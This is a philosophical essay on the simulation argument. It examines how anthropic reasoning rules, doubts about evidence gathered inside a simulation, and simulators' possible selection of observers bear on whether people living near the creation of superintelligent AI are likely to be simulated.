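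| Rule or position | Credence in being a copy, with 1 copy and then 1,000 | Credence that there are 1,000, after the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, as Elga defends it | 1/2, then 99.9% | No answer, since it compares people within one world |
| SSA, counting only exact duplicates | 1/2, then 99.9% | 1/2 |
| SSA, counting everyone on Earth as well | 1/2, then 99.9% | 99.8%, or 1/2 if the simulator copies the whole Earth |
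| SIA | 1/2, then 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Full non-indexical conditioning, from Neal | No answer | 1/2, or 99.8% if the copies differ in some random detail |
| Full indexical conditioning, from Brewer and colleagues, counting everyone on Earth | 1/2, then 99.9% | 99.8%, or 1/2 if the simulator copies the whole Earth |
| Evidence that depends on the outside world, as Weatherson describes it | A human may remain confident of being human | No answer |
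| No rational constraint, as Adlam argues | Any credence, in both cases | 1/2 |
| Algorithmic Idealism, in McQueen and Müller | The question has no answer | No answer |

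## Whether evidence gathered inside a simulation can support the argument

People who know how many copies of them exist need only a rule for dividing their credence among the copies. We don't know how many simulated people there are, so we also have to estimate the number. Bostrom's estimate of how many there could be relies on physics, neuroscience and computer engineering, which are based on observations of our world. If our world is a simulation, those observations may be a poor guide to the computers that run it.

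Some critics conclude that the simulation argument undermines itself. Step by step, the charge is:

1. The evidence that advanced civilisations could run vast numbers of simulations comes from observing our own world.
2. If we are simulated, the simulators' world may have different laws of physics and different materials.
3. So if we are simulated, we have little evidence about how many simulations anyone could run.
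4. The argument gives us reason to think that we may well be simulated.
5. So the more the argument persuades us, the less reason we have to trust the estimate it started from.

This objection is what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the evidence supports a conclusion rather than a reason to think the conclusion false. It doesn't show that we live in the base world, since simulated people could make the same objection.

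### Birch's three assumptions

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom has to distrust some of our evidence while trusting other evidence that is no better. He names three assumptions:

- *Good Evidence*: science gives us good evidence about the physical limits of computing.
- *Impoverished Evidence*: our evidence does not support any claim that bears on whether we are simulated, such as the claim that we have two physical hands.
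- *Parity of Evidence*: our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computing.

These claims can't all be true. If we have good evidence about the limits of computing, then by Parity we also have good evidence that our hands are physical, so Impoverished Evidence is false.

Bostrom can hardly give up Impoverished Evidence, because his indifference principle depends on it. His junk DNA comparison works only because the DNA has no outward signs. If it gave its carriers freckles, you would look in a mirror and ignore the percentage of people who carry it. Similarly, if we have good evidence that our hands are physical, the fraction of people who are simulated should no longer determine our credence that we are too. One of Bostrom's three alternatives would still be true, but we could keep believing that we are unsimulated.

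To give up Parity, Bostrom would have to explain how we can know more about the limits of computing than about our own hands. One suggestion is that simulated people can at least establish a minimum for the simulators' computing power. A real computer must be at least as powerful as any computer it simulates, so if a planet-sized computer in our world could run billions of minds, the simulators' machines must be able to do so too. Birch replies that simulators could make people believe in such a computer without building a powerful virtual machine, by simulating a single observer who seems to see the evidence for it. They might even enjoy creating people whose apparent physics allows more powerful computers than their own, while being able to run very few of these people. A simulated person can safely infer only that some civilisation was able to run at least one simulation.

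Birch thinks the selective scepticism would be reasonable in one situation, Elga's case of exact duplicates. Someone in Dr. Evil's position, with a simulated duplicate, can doubt which of the two they are without doubting their physics, because both hold the same beliefs and the original's are accurate. But this fails wherever their evidence differs. If the duplicate sees bananas in a different colour, neither can be sure what colour bananas are. Bostrom's simulated people need not be exact duplicates of anybody, so he needs a reason to think their evidence about computing is as accurate as that of unsimulated people, and Birch thinks there is none.

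People in an ancestor-simulation may have some reason to think that the physics they observe resembles the true physics. Simulators who want to learn how their ancestors behaved would probably let the simulated people discover roughly the true physics, because a society with different physics would build different machines. But this is a guess about the simulators' motives, and Bostrom's argument was supposed to need very few such guesses.

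### Bostrom's reply

In his FAQ, Bostrom replies that we don't need to know whether our evidence describes the base world, because one of his three alternatives is true either way. If we are in a simulation, then the base world permits simulations and the third alternative, that we are almost certainly simulated, is true. If we are not, then our evidence about computing is accurate and the original reasoning shows that one of the three is true.

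Whether evidence gathered inside a simulation can support the argument depends on the wording of the third alternative. The 2003 version says that almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated. This doesn't follow from our being in a simulation because, as Birch points out, the simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate just one person. Only a weaker claim follows, that either we are simulated or one of the original three alternatives is true. Birch grants this claim for the sake of argument and asks whether it still gives us any reason to think that we are simulated.

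Birch tests this by changing the DNA example. An informant tells you that 60% of people carry the DNA, but this informant is reliable only when talking to non-carriers. So you have learned that *if* you are not a carrier, 60% of people are. Birch doubts that your credence in being a carrier must now be at least 60%.

If you accept indifference and have learned only that 60% of people are carriers if you are not one, your credence that you are a carrier must be at least 60%. If 60% of people are carriers, your credence should be 60%. If the figure is different, you are certainly a carrier. Your overall credence is a weighted average of 60% and 100%, so it can't be less than 60%.

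But the informant's message contains more information than the conditional. Suppose you began by thinking that the true figure was equally likely to be 60% or 10%. Your credences were then:

| True figure | You are a carrier | You are not a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 5% | 45% |

The bare conditional rules out only the 45%, so your credence in being a carrier should be 35/55, or about 64%. Suppose instead that the informant tells non-carriers the truth and gives carriers one of the two figures at random. If you hear "60%", what remains is the 20% in which you are a non-carrier and half of the 35% in which you are a carrier, so your credence in being a carrier should be 17.5/37.5, or about 47%. If the informant says "60%" to every carrier, it should again be about 64%.

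Birch is therefore right that Bostrom's reply doesn't settle the matter, though his objection to the bare conditional fails. How strongly our evidence about computers supports the view that we are simulated depends on how often simulated people would find similar evidence.

### Giving up indifference instead

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, presents the conflict as a choice between indifference and science. He works it out for Boltzmann brains and then applies it to simulations. Let Physics stand for what we take ourselves to know about the physical world, and Sim for the hypothesis that we are simulated. The probability that both are true is $P(\text{Physics}) \times P(\text{Sim} \mid \text{Physics})$, and it is also $P(\text{Sim}) \times P(\text{Physics} \mid \text{Sim})$. Since $P(\text{Sim})$ can't exceed 1,

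$$P(\text{Physics}) \le \frac{P(\text{Physics} \mid \text{Sim})}{P(\text{Sim} \mid \text{Physics})}$$

Suppose our physics has only a 1% chance of being true if we are simulated, but indifference makes us 99% confident of being simulated if our physics is true. Then our credence in our physics can't be higher than about 1%.

Schwarz accepts the physics but rejects the indifference principle. He thinks sceptical scenarios deserve negligible credence from the start, just as we ignore the possibility that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow. He counts simulation as a sceptical scenario because it adds an unnecessary hidden layer of reality. He admits that this begs the question against anyone who believes we are simulated, and says we shouldn't try to argue with sceptics on their own terms.

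He also concedes that if Chalmers is right about eyeballs in rich simulations, and the same goes for tables and trees, simulated people can be right about what exists around them and wrong only in thinking that nothing else exists. An argument that relied only on findings about what exists around them would not undermine itself. This helps with rich simulations, but not with Birch's simulations that need little computing power, where the simulators fake evidence for powerful computers that don't exist.

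### Thomas's expected ratio

Thomas still relies on counting but changes what the evidence has to establish. The usual argument relies on the premise that the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is high, which seems hard to show. Even if we counted every simulation in our world, we would know the ratio only if our world were the base world. Otherwise we would not know how many unsimulated people there are.

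His replacement premise is that the *expected* ratio is high, *conditional on my being unsimulated*. The expected ratio is the average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities. If I am unsimulated, our physics is the physics of the base world, so we can use it to estimate what our descendants might do. The expected ratio can be high even when the actual ratio is probably zero, just as a lottery ticket that will probably win nothing can have a high expected value.

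Thomas counts only people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. He then assumes a principle he calls Calibration, which restates the indifference principle in terms of odds: if all you know is that you belong to this class and that the ratio within it is $r$, the odds that you are simulated are $r$ to 1.

Let $S$ mean that I am simulated and $U$ that I am not. For each possible ratio $r$, Calibration gives

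$$P(S \text{ and } r) = r \times P(U \text{ and } r)$$

Adding up over all possible ratios,

$$P(S) \ge \sum_r r \, P(U \text{ and } r) = P(U) \sum_r r \, P(r \mid U)$$

The last sum is the expected ratio conditional on my being unsimulated. Dividing both sides by $P(U)$ gives the result:

$$\frac{P(S)}{P(U)} \ge E[r \mid U]$$

The odds of being simulated are at least as high as the expected ratio. They can be higher because $P(S)$ also covers worlds with no unsimulated people in the class, where the ratio is undefined. For instance, aliens who have never had anything like a 21st century might have invented ours.

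The derivation treats membership of the class as my only evidence, so Thomas needs a further premise, Admissibility, which is that the rest of what I know does not change the odds that I am simulated, or the expected ratio if I am not. This makes it hard to choose the class. If it includes only people with exactly my evidence, Admissibility is trivially true, but there may be few simulated people like that and the expected ratio may be low. The ratio may be high for a class that includes most people who have ever lived, but it is then harder to be sure that nothing else I know is relevant. Thomas points out that if the expected ratio is enormous, the odds will still be high unless Admissibility fails badly.

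### Two ways to read a 1% chance

Suppose that, if I am unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that the world contains a million simulated people for each unsimulated one, and a 99% chance that it contains none. The expected ratio is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the odds that I am simulated are 10,000 to 1. We can check this by assigning 99 units of probability to being unsimulated in a world with no simulated people, and 1 unit to being unsimulated in the world with them. By Calibration, being simulated in the latter world gets a million units, which is 10,000 times the other two combined.

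Suppose instead that 1% is my prior for such a world, before I consider who in it I might be. Under SSA, with simulated and unsimulated people in one reference class, my credence in the crowded world stays at 1%, so my credence in being simulated is just under 1%.

| | 1% if I am unsimulated (Thomas) | 1% prior, with SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that I am simulated | 99.99% | just under 1% |
| Credence that the world is crowded with simulations | 99.99% | 1% |
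| The same credence, if I learn that I am unsimulated | 1% | about 1 in 99 million |
| Expected ratio, if I am unsimulated | 10,000 | about 0.01 |

Thomas's inequality holds in both columns. In the second, the odds of being simulated are about 1 to 99, which matches an expected ratio of about 0.01. The columns differ in what I should think about the future if I learn that I am unsimulated. Under SSA, I would be very unlikely to be one of the few unsimulated people in a world with many simulated ones, so this discovery would make me almost certain that nobody will ever run simulations. On Thomas's reading, I should go back to the 1% estimate I would get from studying computers and politics.

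SIA gives the same figures as Thomas's column even from a 1% prior, assuming that both worlds have equally many unsimulated people. It multiplies the weight of the crowded world by about a million, but all the extra weight goes to simulated people, so the credence in that world conditional on being unsimulated is still 1%. Thomas doesn't state SIA as a premise, and Calibration covers only comparisons between people within one world. But anyone who keeps an ordinary forecast conditional on being unsimulated accepts, in this example, a result that follows from SIA and is inconsistent with SSA.

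One point in Thomas's favour is that engineers who estimate what our descendants will build normally assume they live in the base world, so their 1% is naturally conditional on that assumption. Under SSA they would have to revise it drastically if they learned that this assumption was correct, which is as strange as Joe's confidence about his quantum device. But the derivation doesn't tell people who accept Calibration which belief to change, so they could decide that the engineers' forecast was too high instead of concluding that they themselves are simulated.

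Thomas's reading also makes the result extremely sensitive to small probabilities. On Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized computer could run about a million human histories per second, or about 30 trillion in a year. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that our descendants will run such a computer for a year, the expected ratio is about 30,000. If the chance is one in a quadrillion, the ratio is 0.03. I doubt that anyone can tell those two chances apart, yet the first makes it nearly certain that we are simulated, while with the second our credence could be as low as 3%.

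### Kipping's even odds

The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, concludes that we are slightly more likely to be in the base world than in a simulation. He compares two hypotheses. On one, somebody runs simulations with conscious inhabitants, and there are $N$ simulated worlds besides the base world. On the other, nobody ever does, whether because civilisations die out or because they are not interested. He gives each a prior of 1/2. Since we were certain to find ourselves in some world on either hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credences stay at 1/2. The probability that we are in the base world is therefore

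$$P(\text{base}) = \frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{N+1}$$

For a million simulated worlds this is 50.00005%. However large $N$ is, the probability that we are simulated stays just under a half.

The half comes entirely from the prior. With a prior of 1% for the simulation hypothesis, the same calculation gives just under 1%, as in the SSA column above, and a prior of 90% gives just under 90%. Kipping treats equal priors as the standard choice when nothing favours either hypothesis, and suggests that the simulation hypothesis might deserve a lower prior because it is more complex. But an even split depends on how one counts the hypotheses. Kipping merges two of Bostrom's three alternatives into one, and if each of the three had a prior of 1/3, we would be just under 1/3 confident that we are simulated. The step that leaves the priors unchanged is also disputable. Under SIA,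 with equal priors, the chance of being in the base world is $2/(N+2)$, or about two in a million.

Kipping also considers what would change if we started running simulations with conscious inhabitants. That would refute the hypothesis that nobody ever does, and he concludes that we would then almost certainly be simulated. Thomas disagrees, citing the philosopher Peter Lewis's point that most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations of their own. Suppose the base world runs 100 simulations and each of those runs 100 more. Only 101 of the 10,101 worlds then contain simulations, and one of those is the base world.

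The same example supports both conclusions, depending on what one believed before. Someone with Kipping's priors starts with a credence of about 50% that they are in the base world, and it falls to 1/101, or about 1%, when they find that their world contains simulations. Someone who was already sure that the worlds had this structure starts with a credence of 1/10,101, and the same discovery raises it to about 1%. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* adds that it might rise further, because an attempt to run a simulation inside another can fail if the underlying computers are not powerful enough. If such attempts always failed, a civilisation that managed to run a simulation would know that it was in the base world.

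### What faked evidence would change

Kipping's basic calculation is the least vulnerable to faked evidence because it uses almost none. He points out that a simulator could have invented our records and memories, so he relies only on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". A simulator can't fake that, but knowing that we think doesn't tell us how many simulations there are, which is why the answer is so close to the prior. Faked evidence becomes a problem once he considers what would happen if we ran simulations ourselves, because simulators could make us believe that our computers were running conscious simulations when they weren't.

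Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, try another way to do without evidence about Earth's computers. They argue that the most common ways of producing any observation will be those that take the fewest resources. For example, most people have seen many nuclear explosions on film and none in reality. Since simulating a world should take fewer resources than making one, most observations of a world should come from simulations. They recognise that the argument also requires advanced civilisations to have plenty of computing power, and they hold that technology tends to reduce the resources computation needs anywhere, not just on Earth. But we learned this by observing our own world, just as we learned that films take fewer resources than bombs, so their argument doesn't escape the objection.

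Bostrom's original argument is more vulnerable when read as establishing facts about the base world. Simulators who can choose the apparent laws of physics can make computing seem to require a trillionth of the resources it really does, and the people they deceive cannot correct for this. His reply in the FAQ defends a claim with four alternatives, but it doesn't establish how confident we should be that we are simulated.

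Thomas's version holds up better, because he uses the evidence about computing only on the assumption that we are unsimulated, and in that case no simulator has faked it. If he then concludes that we are simulated, he loses any right to assume that the simulators' physics is like ours, but he never needed to assume it. (Weatherson's worry, that people in the base world may have evidence that simulated people lack, would still count against Admissibility.)

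Simulators can still affect the result through what they let people see. The ratio has to count simulated people whose evidence resembles ours, including our evidence that computers could one day run minds. In the example with odds of 10,000 to 1, suppose only one simulated person in a thousand sees such evidence, while every unsimulated person does. The expected ratio among people like us then falls to 10, and the odds fall to 10 to 1. If every simulator hid this evidence from the people they simulated, the ratio would be zero, and anyone who had seen the evidence could be sure of living in the base world.

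## What an observation shows when a simulator may have chosen it

Simulators can favour certain observations as well as hide them. If they prefer to simulate people who see a particular thing, seeing it is a reason to suspect that you are in a simulation. Whether an observation is evidence for simulation therefore depends on how we assume simulators select observations.

*How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001), an early paper on this point, argues that if simulators prefer pivotal people and events, you should raise your estimate of the chance that the people and events around you are pivotal. Full detail takes a lot of computation, so people who simulate history might concentrate on the parts that interest them, just as engineers who simulate a vibrating aircraft wing use finer detail where the wing bends most. If every simulation faithfully reproduced all of human history, living in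 one would have almost no implications for the people inside.

### The counting rule

Suppose the base world has 1,000 people, one of whom plays a pivotal role in its history. Their descendants rerun that history ten times and change nothing. The simulations contain ten pivotal people and 9,990 ordinary ones, compared with one and 999 in the base world. Everyone should put the odds of being simulated at 10 to 1, so being pivotal is no evidence of being simulated.

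If the descendants instead simulate 5,000 pivotal people and 5,000 ordinary ones, a pivotal person should put the odds of being simulated at 5,000 to 1, and an ordinary person at 5,000 to 999, or about 5 to 1. Both policies produce 10,000 simulated people, so someone who didn't yet know their role would start at 10 to 1 under either. But under the second policy, learning that you are pivotal multiplies those odds by 500, and learning that you are ordinary roughly halves them.

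These figures require only the indifference principle. A pivotal person compares 5,000 simulated pivotal people with one who isn't simulated, and doesn't have to suppose that they could have been somebody ordinary.

If you don't know the policy, you average over the ones you think possible:

$$\frac{P(\text{simulated} \mid E)}{P(\text{unsimulated} \mid E)} = \frac{\sum_k P(k)\, N_k(E)}{N_0(E)}$$

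Here $E$ is the observation, $N_0(E)$ is the number of unsimulated people who make it, and $N_k(E)$ is the number of simulated people who make it under policy $k$. $P(k)$ is your credence in that policy given that you are unsimulated. This is Thomas's expected ratio, applied to the people who make the observation. It assumes that $N_0(E)$ is the same under every policy and leaves out worlds in which no unsimulated person makes the observation.

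| Policy | Simulated pivotal people | Simulated ordinary people | Odds for a pivotal person | Odds for an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten faithful reruns | 10 | 9,990 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Half pivotal, half ordinary | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 to 1 | about 5 to 1 |
| Ordinary people only | 0 | 10,000 | zero | about 10 to 1 |
| 90% chance of faithful reruns, 10% of half and half | 509 expected | 9,491 expected | 509 to 1 | about 9.5 to 1 |
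| 50% chance of faithful reruns, 50% of ordinary people only | 5 expected | 9,995 expected | 5 to 1 | about 10 to 1 |

In the last two rows, a 10% credence in simulators who favour pivotal people raises a pivotal person's odds from 10 to 509, while a 50% credence in simulators who avoid them only halves the odds. The rule averages numbers of people, so simulators who make a great many people like you can outweigh simulators who make none, even if the simulators who make many are improbable. The result can therefore depend mostly on a guess about unlikely simulators.

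In all of these cases somebody runs simulations. Suppose instead that there is a 99% chance that nobody does and a 1% chance that somebody makes 5,000 pivotal and 5,000 ordinary people. You find that you are pivotal. If the 1% is your credence on the assumption that you are unsimulated, the counting rule gives odds of 50 to 1 that you are simulated, or 98%. SIA gives the same answer if the 1% is your prior. Under SSA, with everybody in the reference class, your credence is 82%. But if the class contains only pivotal people, every member is pivotal whether or not anyone runs simulations, so you learn nothing from being pivotal, and your credence that you are simulated is just under 1%.

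If you know that simulators favour people like you, it is hard to deny that your position is evidence that you are simulated. Whether it is also evidence that such simulators exist depends on the unsettled dispute over the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the self-indication assumption (SIA) and reference classes.

### Living shortly before superintelligent AI

Turchin and colleagues list being untypical as one of the things that people in a simulation might notice about themselves. The best-known application of this idea is to people who work on superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) or who live just before it is created.

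The forum post *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* has two premises. The first is that someone in the base world is very unlikely to be involved in creating superintelligent AI. At least a hundred billion humans have lived, and perhaps a thousand of them were the first to try to influence this event, which might be the most important in history. A soul assigned to a random human body would have a 1 in 100 million chance of becoming one of those thousand. The chance is even smaller if we count observer-moments, since even these people spend most of their time thinking about something else.

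The second premise is that a simulated person is quite likely to be involved. A superintelligent AI may want to know what other AIs exist elsewhere in the universe, because they could be enemies or trading partners. It can't visit them, so it repeatedly simulates the ways they might have come into being, with slightly different starting conditions each time. To save computation, it runs thoughts more often the more they affect what the final AI is like. The author expects early safety thinkers to appear in these simulations more often than researchers who only make AI more capable, because those researchers have less effect on what the AI ends up wanting. The author admits that this premise is shaky.

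*Our Reality*, a forum post from 2025, describes the simulator as a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a superintelligent AI whose goal has no value for humans. As it expands through space, it must decide how much of its resources to devote to military capacity. There are far fewer kinds of evolved mind than of superintelligent AI, so it simulates evolved species up to the point where they build an AI and records what they build. It saves computation by faking most of the cosmos and most of history, and perhaps by leaving many apparent people without consciousness.

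The post lists about twenty things that this would explain, including our nearness to superintelligent AI, our interest in it, the silence of aliens, the amount of suffering in the world and the lack of a satisfying plot in history. But an observation favours simulation only if it is more common among simulated people than among unsimulated ones. People in the base world would presumably suffer too, so suffering is no reason to think that there is a simulator, though it is some reason to think that any simulator is indifferent rather than kind. A plotless history is also what one would expect in the base world. The post counts both the complexity of nature and the simplicity of its mathematical laws as support, though it concedes that these are in tension.

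A few items on the list would be surprising in the base world. One is living just before such an important event, and another is being interested in it. The post adds that we live early in the history of the universe. An AI created early has time to claim more space, so a simulator that wants to know its likely rivals should pay more attention to early civilisations. (The post also counts the speed of recent progress in computing and AI, which it says looks artificially accelerated.)

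### Scott Alexander's 66%

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the argument in one paragraph of *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 66% chance that the singularity, the upheaval he expects superintelligent AI to bring, is "intimately related to the universe being a simulation". By this he also means that knowing what the simulators want would predict some of the coming events better than ordinary forecasting does.

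Alexander reasons that unsimulated people are spread over all of history, while simulated people cluster around the singularity, because civilisations will most want to simulate that period. He concludes that the closer you are to it, the stronger your evidence of being simulated. He counts both closeness in time, such as living a few years before advanced AI rather than in 1500, and personal closeness, such as working at an AI company. He thinks his average reader is closer than 99.99% of all people in history, and that he is closer than 99.999%.

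Alexander first argues against simulation on the grounds that it is too weird, then adds that the reasoning works in reverse for people who live far from the AI industry and take no interest in it, as it does for the ordinary people in the example above. A critic who replied to this forecast took the first argument to be the only one.

If only one unsimulated person in 10,000 is as close as Alexander's average reader, closeness can multiply the odds of being simulated by at most 10,000, and only if every simulated person is that close. People alive today make up about 8% of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, so living now can multiply the odds by at most 12.5. To reach 10,000, personal closeness would have to multiply them by at least another 800.

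For Alexander himself, the full factor would be 100,000. A credence of 66% is odds of about 2 to 1, so if he applied the whole factor, he must have started at about 50,000 to 1 against. He doesn't say where he started, but more likely he discounts the factor heavily because he doubts this kind of reasoning. In that case, the 66% reflects his doubts at least as much as the calculation.

### Why a simulator would return to turning points

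Commenters on *Our Reality* offer a statistical reason for the claim that simulated people cluster around the singularity. A simulator could run history from the Big Bang an enormous number of times and count the results, or it could use importance sampling, which here means running more simulations from the points where small changes lead to very different outcomes.

One commenter explains this with a computer program that plays poker. To find out how well the program plays, you could have it play 100 million hands, or you could deal 100,000 starting positions and play each one 100 times. In most of these positions, the program folds a bad hand every time, so further plays add no information. You therefore take the 10,000 positions with the most variable results and play each of those another 1,000 times. After these two rounds, you have played 20 million hands, with 1,100 plays for each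 uncertain position and 100 for each predictable one. You then repeat the procedure for the next cards on the table.

A simulator studying how often evolved species build dangerous AI could do the same with history. It would learn little by rerunning a century that always ends the same way. The commenter infers that people in such simulations should see important events depend on coincidences that could have gone either way, and should see this less often in unimportant events. In reply, another commenter notes the odd consequence that anyone who reliably steers the world towards a predictable outcome reduces the number of simulations they appear in.

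This is a real prediction, but it is hard to test because the base world has close calls too, and people remember them. A comment on a different post compares this to looking at a long random string of zeros and ones and remembering only the stretches where one digit repeats. You would think the string has a pattern it doesn't have.

Importance sampling also supports less of Alexander's argument than it seems to. Suppose the simulator goes back to 2020 and reruns the whole world a thousand times. A baker in Lyon is copied as often as an AI researcher in San Francisco. The date gives both of them evidence that they are simulated, but the researcher's job adds no further evidence, just as being pivotal adds none when the descendants rerun everybody's history. The job matters only if the simulator leaves out most other people or replaces them with unconscious stand-ins.

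Stand-ins might save a lot of computation. A commenter on *Why I think we live in a “simulation”* estimates that a stand-in would need at least a thousandth of the computation of a conscious person. Suppose a full simulation of history contains a hundred billion conscious people, a million of whom are influential. At that minimum, a version with stand-ins for everyone else would use as much computation as 101 million conscious people. The simulator could run about 990 of these in place of one full simulation, which would create 990 million influential people instead of one million, and no conscious ordinary people. Personal closeness could then account for most of the factor that Alexander needs. But neither the importance of AI nor the statistics of turning points shows that simulators would choose which people are conscious in this way.

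The present may also not be the turning point. The critic who replied to Alexander suspects that the Second World War did more to determine how AI turns out than anything people do now. If AI companies are caught in a race that nobody can stop, an efficient simulator would use its computation to simulate earlier decades, when the outcome was still open.

### How a 1% suspicion becomes 98%

A person who was born into some unique situation, and compares it to being the tallest person in the world, asks on a forum: *Is my distinctiveness evidence for being in a simulation?* The question comes with a calculation. The prior probability of being in a simulation is 0.01. The probability of being so distinctive is 0.5 for someone in a simulation and 0.0001 for someone outside one. In odds form,

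$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.5}{0.0001} = \frac{5{,}000}{99} \approx 50.5$$

so the person should be about 98% confident of being simulated.

The 98% does follow from these three inputs, but the prior isn't what drives it. Lowering the prior to 0.001 still gives 83%. The 0.5 matters much more:

| Probability that a simulated person is this distinctive | Resulting credence in being simulated |
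|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% |

The poster's only support for the 0.5 is an assumption that simulated observers are likely to be special, and the poster wonders whether that assumption is the mistake. If the other people in a simulated world are also conscious, few of its inhabitants can be special, and such worlds contain far more observers than worlds where they aren't.

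The counting rule shows how serious this doubt is. Suppose two simulator policies are equally likely. Under the first, the simulator makes a world of eight billion conscious people, of whom one in 10,000 is distinctive. Under the second, it makes a single conscious person, who is always distinctive. The average of the two proportions is about 0.5, which may be where such a figure comes from. But we should weight each proportion by the number of people simulated, and the first policy produces nearly all of them. About one simulated person in 10,000 is then distinctive, so 0.5 falls to 0.0001 and 98% falls to 1%. Restoring the 0.5 would take about eight billion one-person simulations for every full one. Bostrom's warning about me-simulations rests on the same kind of count.

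The poster later decided that the calculation was a version of the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, which seems only partly right. Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher relies on SIA, but the forum calculation doesn't need it. Someone who uses SSA and starts with a 1% credence in a world where nearly everyone is simulated and half of them are distinctive will also end up at about 98%. The conclusion is presumptuous mainly because it assumes that simulators strongly favor unusual people.

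### Everyone is unusual in some way

The 0.0001 is questionable too. It is the chance that an unsimulated person is distinctive in one particular way, but the poster would presumably have asked the same question about some other distinction. If there are a thousand independent distinctions, each held by one person in 10,000, about 9.5% of people have at least one. Replacing 0.0001 with 0.095 and keeping the 0.5 gives a 5% credence in being simulated.

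A commenter on *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* makes a similar objection using his own name, Alex. Given that his name is Alex, the probability that it is Alex is 1, so he sees nothing to explain. He adds that everyone is special within their own system of beliefs, and compares the argument to reasoning that one's belief in Zeus makes Zeus more likely to be real. The post's author answers that a soul looking down on the world before being assigned a body would notice the people about to influence the most consequential event in history, but would not notice a man because his name was Alex. The commenter replies that people in many fields think they are in that position.

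A trait can be rare without being of interest to simulators. A name that one person in a thousand has is just as rare among simulated people as among unsimulated ones, unless simulators select for it, so having it doesn't change the odds that one is simulated. But it is easy to invent a selection policy after noticing what is special about oneself. A first-century preacher who expected the world to end within a generation could have argued that simulators would want to study the last days, and a chess champion could imagine simulators who love chess. The argument that simulators would be interested in AI is better than these if there are reasons, independent of who one is, to think that advanced civilisations would study its origins.

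Another objection is that interest in AI and interest in simulations have common causes. Curiosity and a taste for big questions lead some people both to work on AI and to read blogs about simulation arguments, so it is no surprise that a reader of such an argument is close to AI. The commenter Alex estimates that someone interested in AI is almost certain to have heard of the simulation argument.

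Treating two correlated observations as independent counts some of the same evidence twice. Suppose one person in 10,000 is close to AI and one person in 10,000 has thought hard about the simulation argument. If these traits were independent, only one person in 100 million would have both. If the same people have both, the figure is still one in 10,000, and the second observation adds nothing to the first. *Our Reality* comes close to this mistake when it lists our nearness to the singularity and its readers' interest in the singularity as separate points.

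An interest in AI may lead people both to work close to it and to hear the simulation argument, but being close to AI can still be evidence of being simulated. If simulators make a thousand people who are close to AI for every unsimulated one, then someone close to AI should put the odds that they are simulated at 1,000 to 1, however they became interested in it. The shared cause is a stronger objection when an outsider takes the number of people near AI who think they are simulated as evidence that they are. The outsider should expect many of them to think so whether or not it is true, because they are the people who have heard the argument.

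### Simulators with other interests

Even if most observers are simulated, their simulators may have no interest in the origins of AI.

*Why I think we live in a “simulation”* argues that our world looks designed to entertain. It cites public figures who would suit a novel and people with fitting names, such as the competitive eater Joey Chestnut. It also finds hidden meanings in the names of the heads of AI companies, such as "Altman" as an alternative to man. *Our Reality* argues that history's broken plotlines and uncensored tragedies are a sign of simulators who are gathering data. The two posts describe the same world, but each cites the features that its proposed simulator would have produced. One commenter points out that our sense of a good story comes from the world we live in, so we should expect to find that world interesting.

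Living close to the creation of AI would be different evidence if the simulators had other aims. A commenter on *Our Reality* suggests that they are trying to solve philosophy and want to see how other civilisations approach it. In a discussion of Katja Grace's *are we so good to simulate*, someone with the same idea says they would stop such a simulation before its inhabitants created AI, and would look for civilisations that spend a long time reflecting. Most simulated people would then live in civilisations of that kind, so finding yourself in a hurried race to build AI would be evidence against being simulated.

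| What the simulators want | Whom they simulate most | What living near advanced AI shows |
|---|---|---|
| To learn what rival AIs are like | People who influence the first superintelligent AI | Favours simulation |
| To bring back everyone who has died | Everyone in history, equally often | Nothing |
| To be entertained | People with dramatic lives | Depends on whether AI makes a good story |
| To solve philosophy | Civilisations that reflect for a long time | Probably counts against simulation |
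| To learn how a species' biology shapes its values | Its evolutionary ancestors | Counts against simulation |

A commenter on Grace's post guesses that perhaps half of the simulations run for science or trade would match our rough position, with the singularity close and people's decisions seeming to matter. Someone who accepts that guess need not worry much about the other rows of the table, since the counting rule gives most weight to the policy that creates the most people like us. The commenter stresses that uncertainty about the whole model matters more than any particular figure. The counting rule makes that uncertainty hard to handle, because a simulator with a slightly different purpose may create a million times more or fewer people like us.

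Some AIs may not need such simulations. *Our Reality* allows that superintelligent AIs might be able to predict one another from game theory, or might estimate what kinds of AI evolved species build without running anything conscious. One commenter compares this to how engineers simulate aircraft without modelling every molecule. A crude model may be enough to learn roughly what sort of AI humans would build, and a simulator could run far more crude models than detailed ones.

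### A world that looks unsimulated

The critic who replied to Alexander also argues that the ordinary look of our world is evidence against simulation. Many of the worlds a future civilisation might simulate would be recognisable as simulations. Some would have no history before a certain date, and in others the simulator would appear in person, perhaps as a god. Our world seems to have a coherent past going back to the Big Bang. An unsimulated world is sure to look like that, but only some simulated ones would.

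The counting rule supports this. If 1% of simulated people live in worlds that look unsimulated, seeing such a world divides the odds of being simulated by 100, so odds of 10,000 to 1 fall to 100 to 1.

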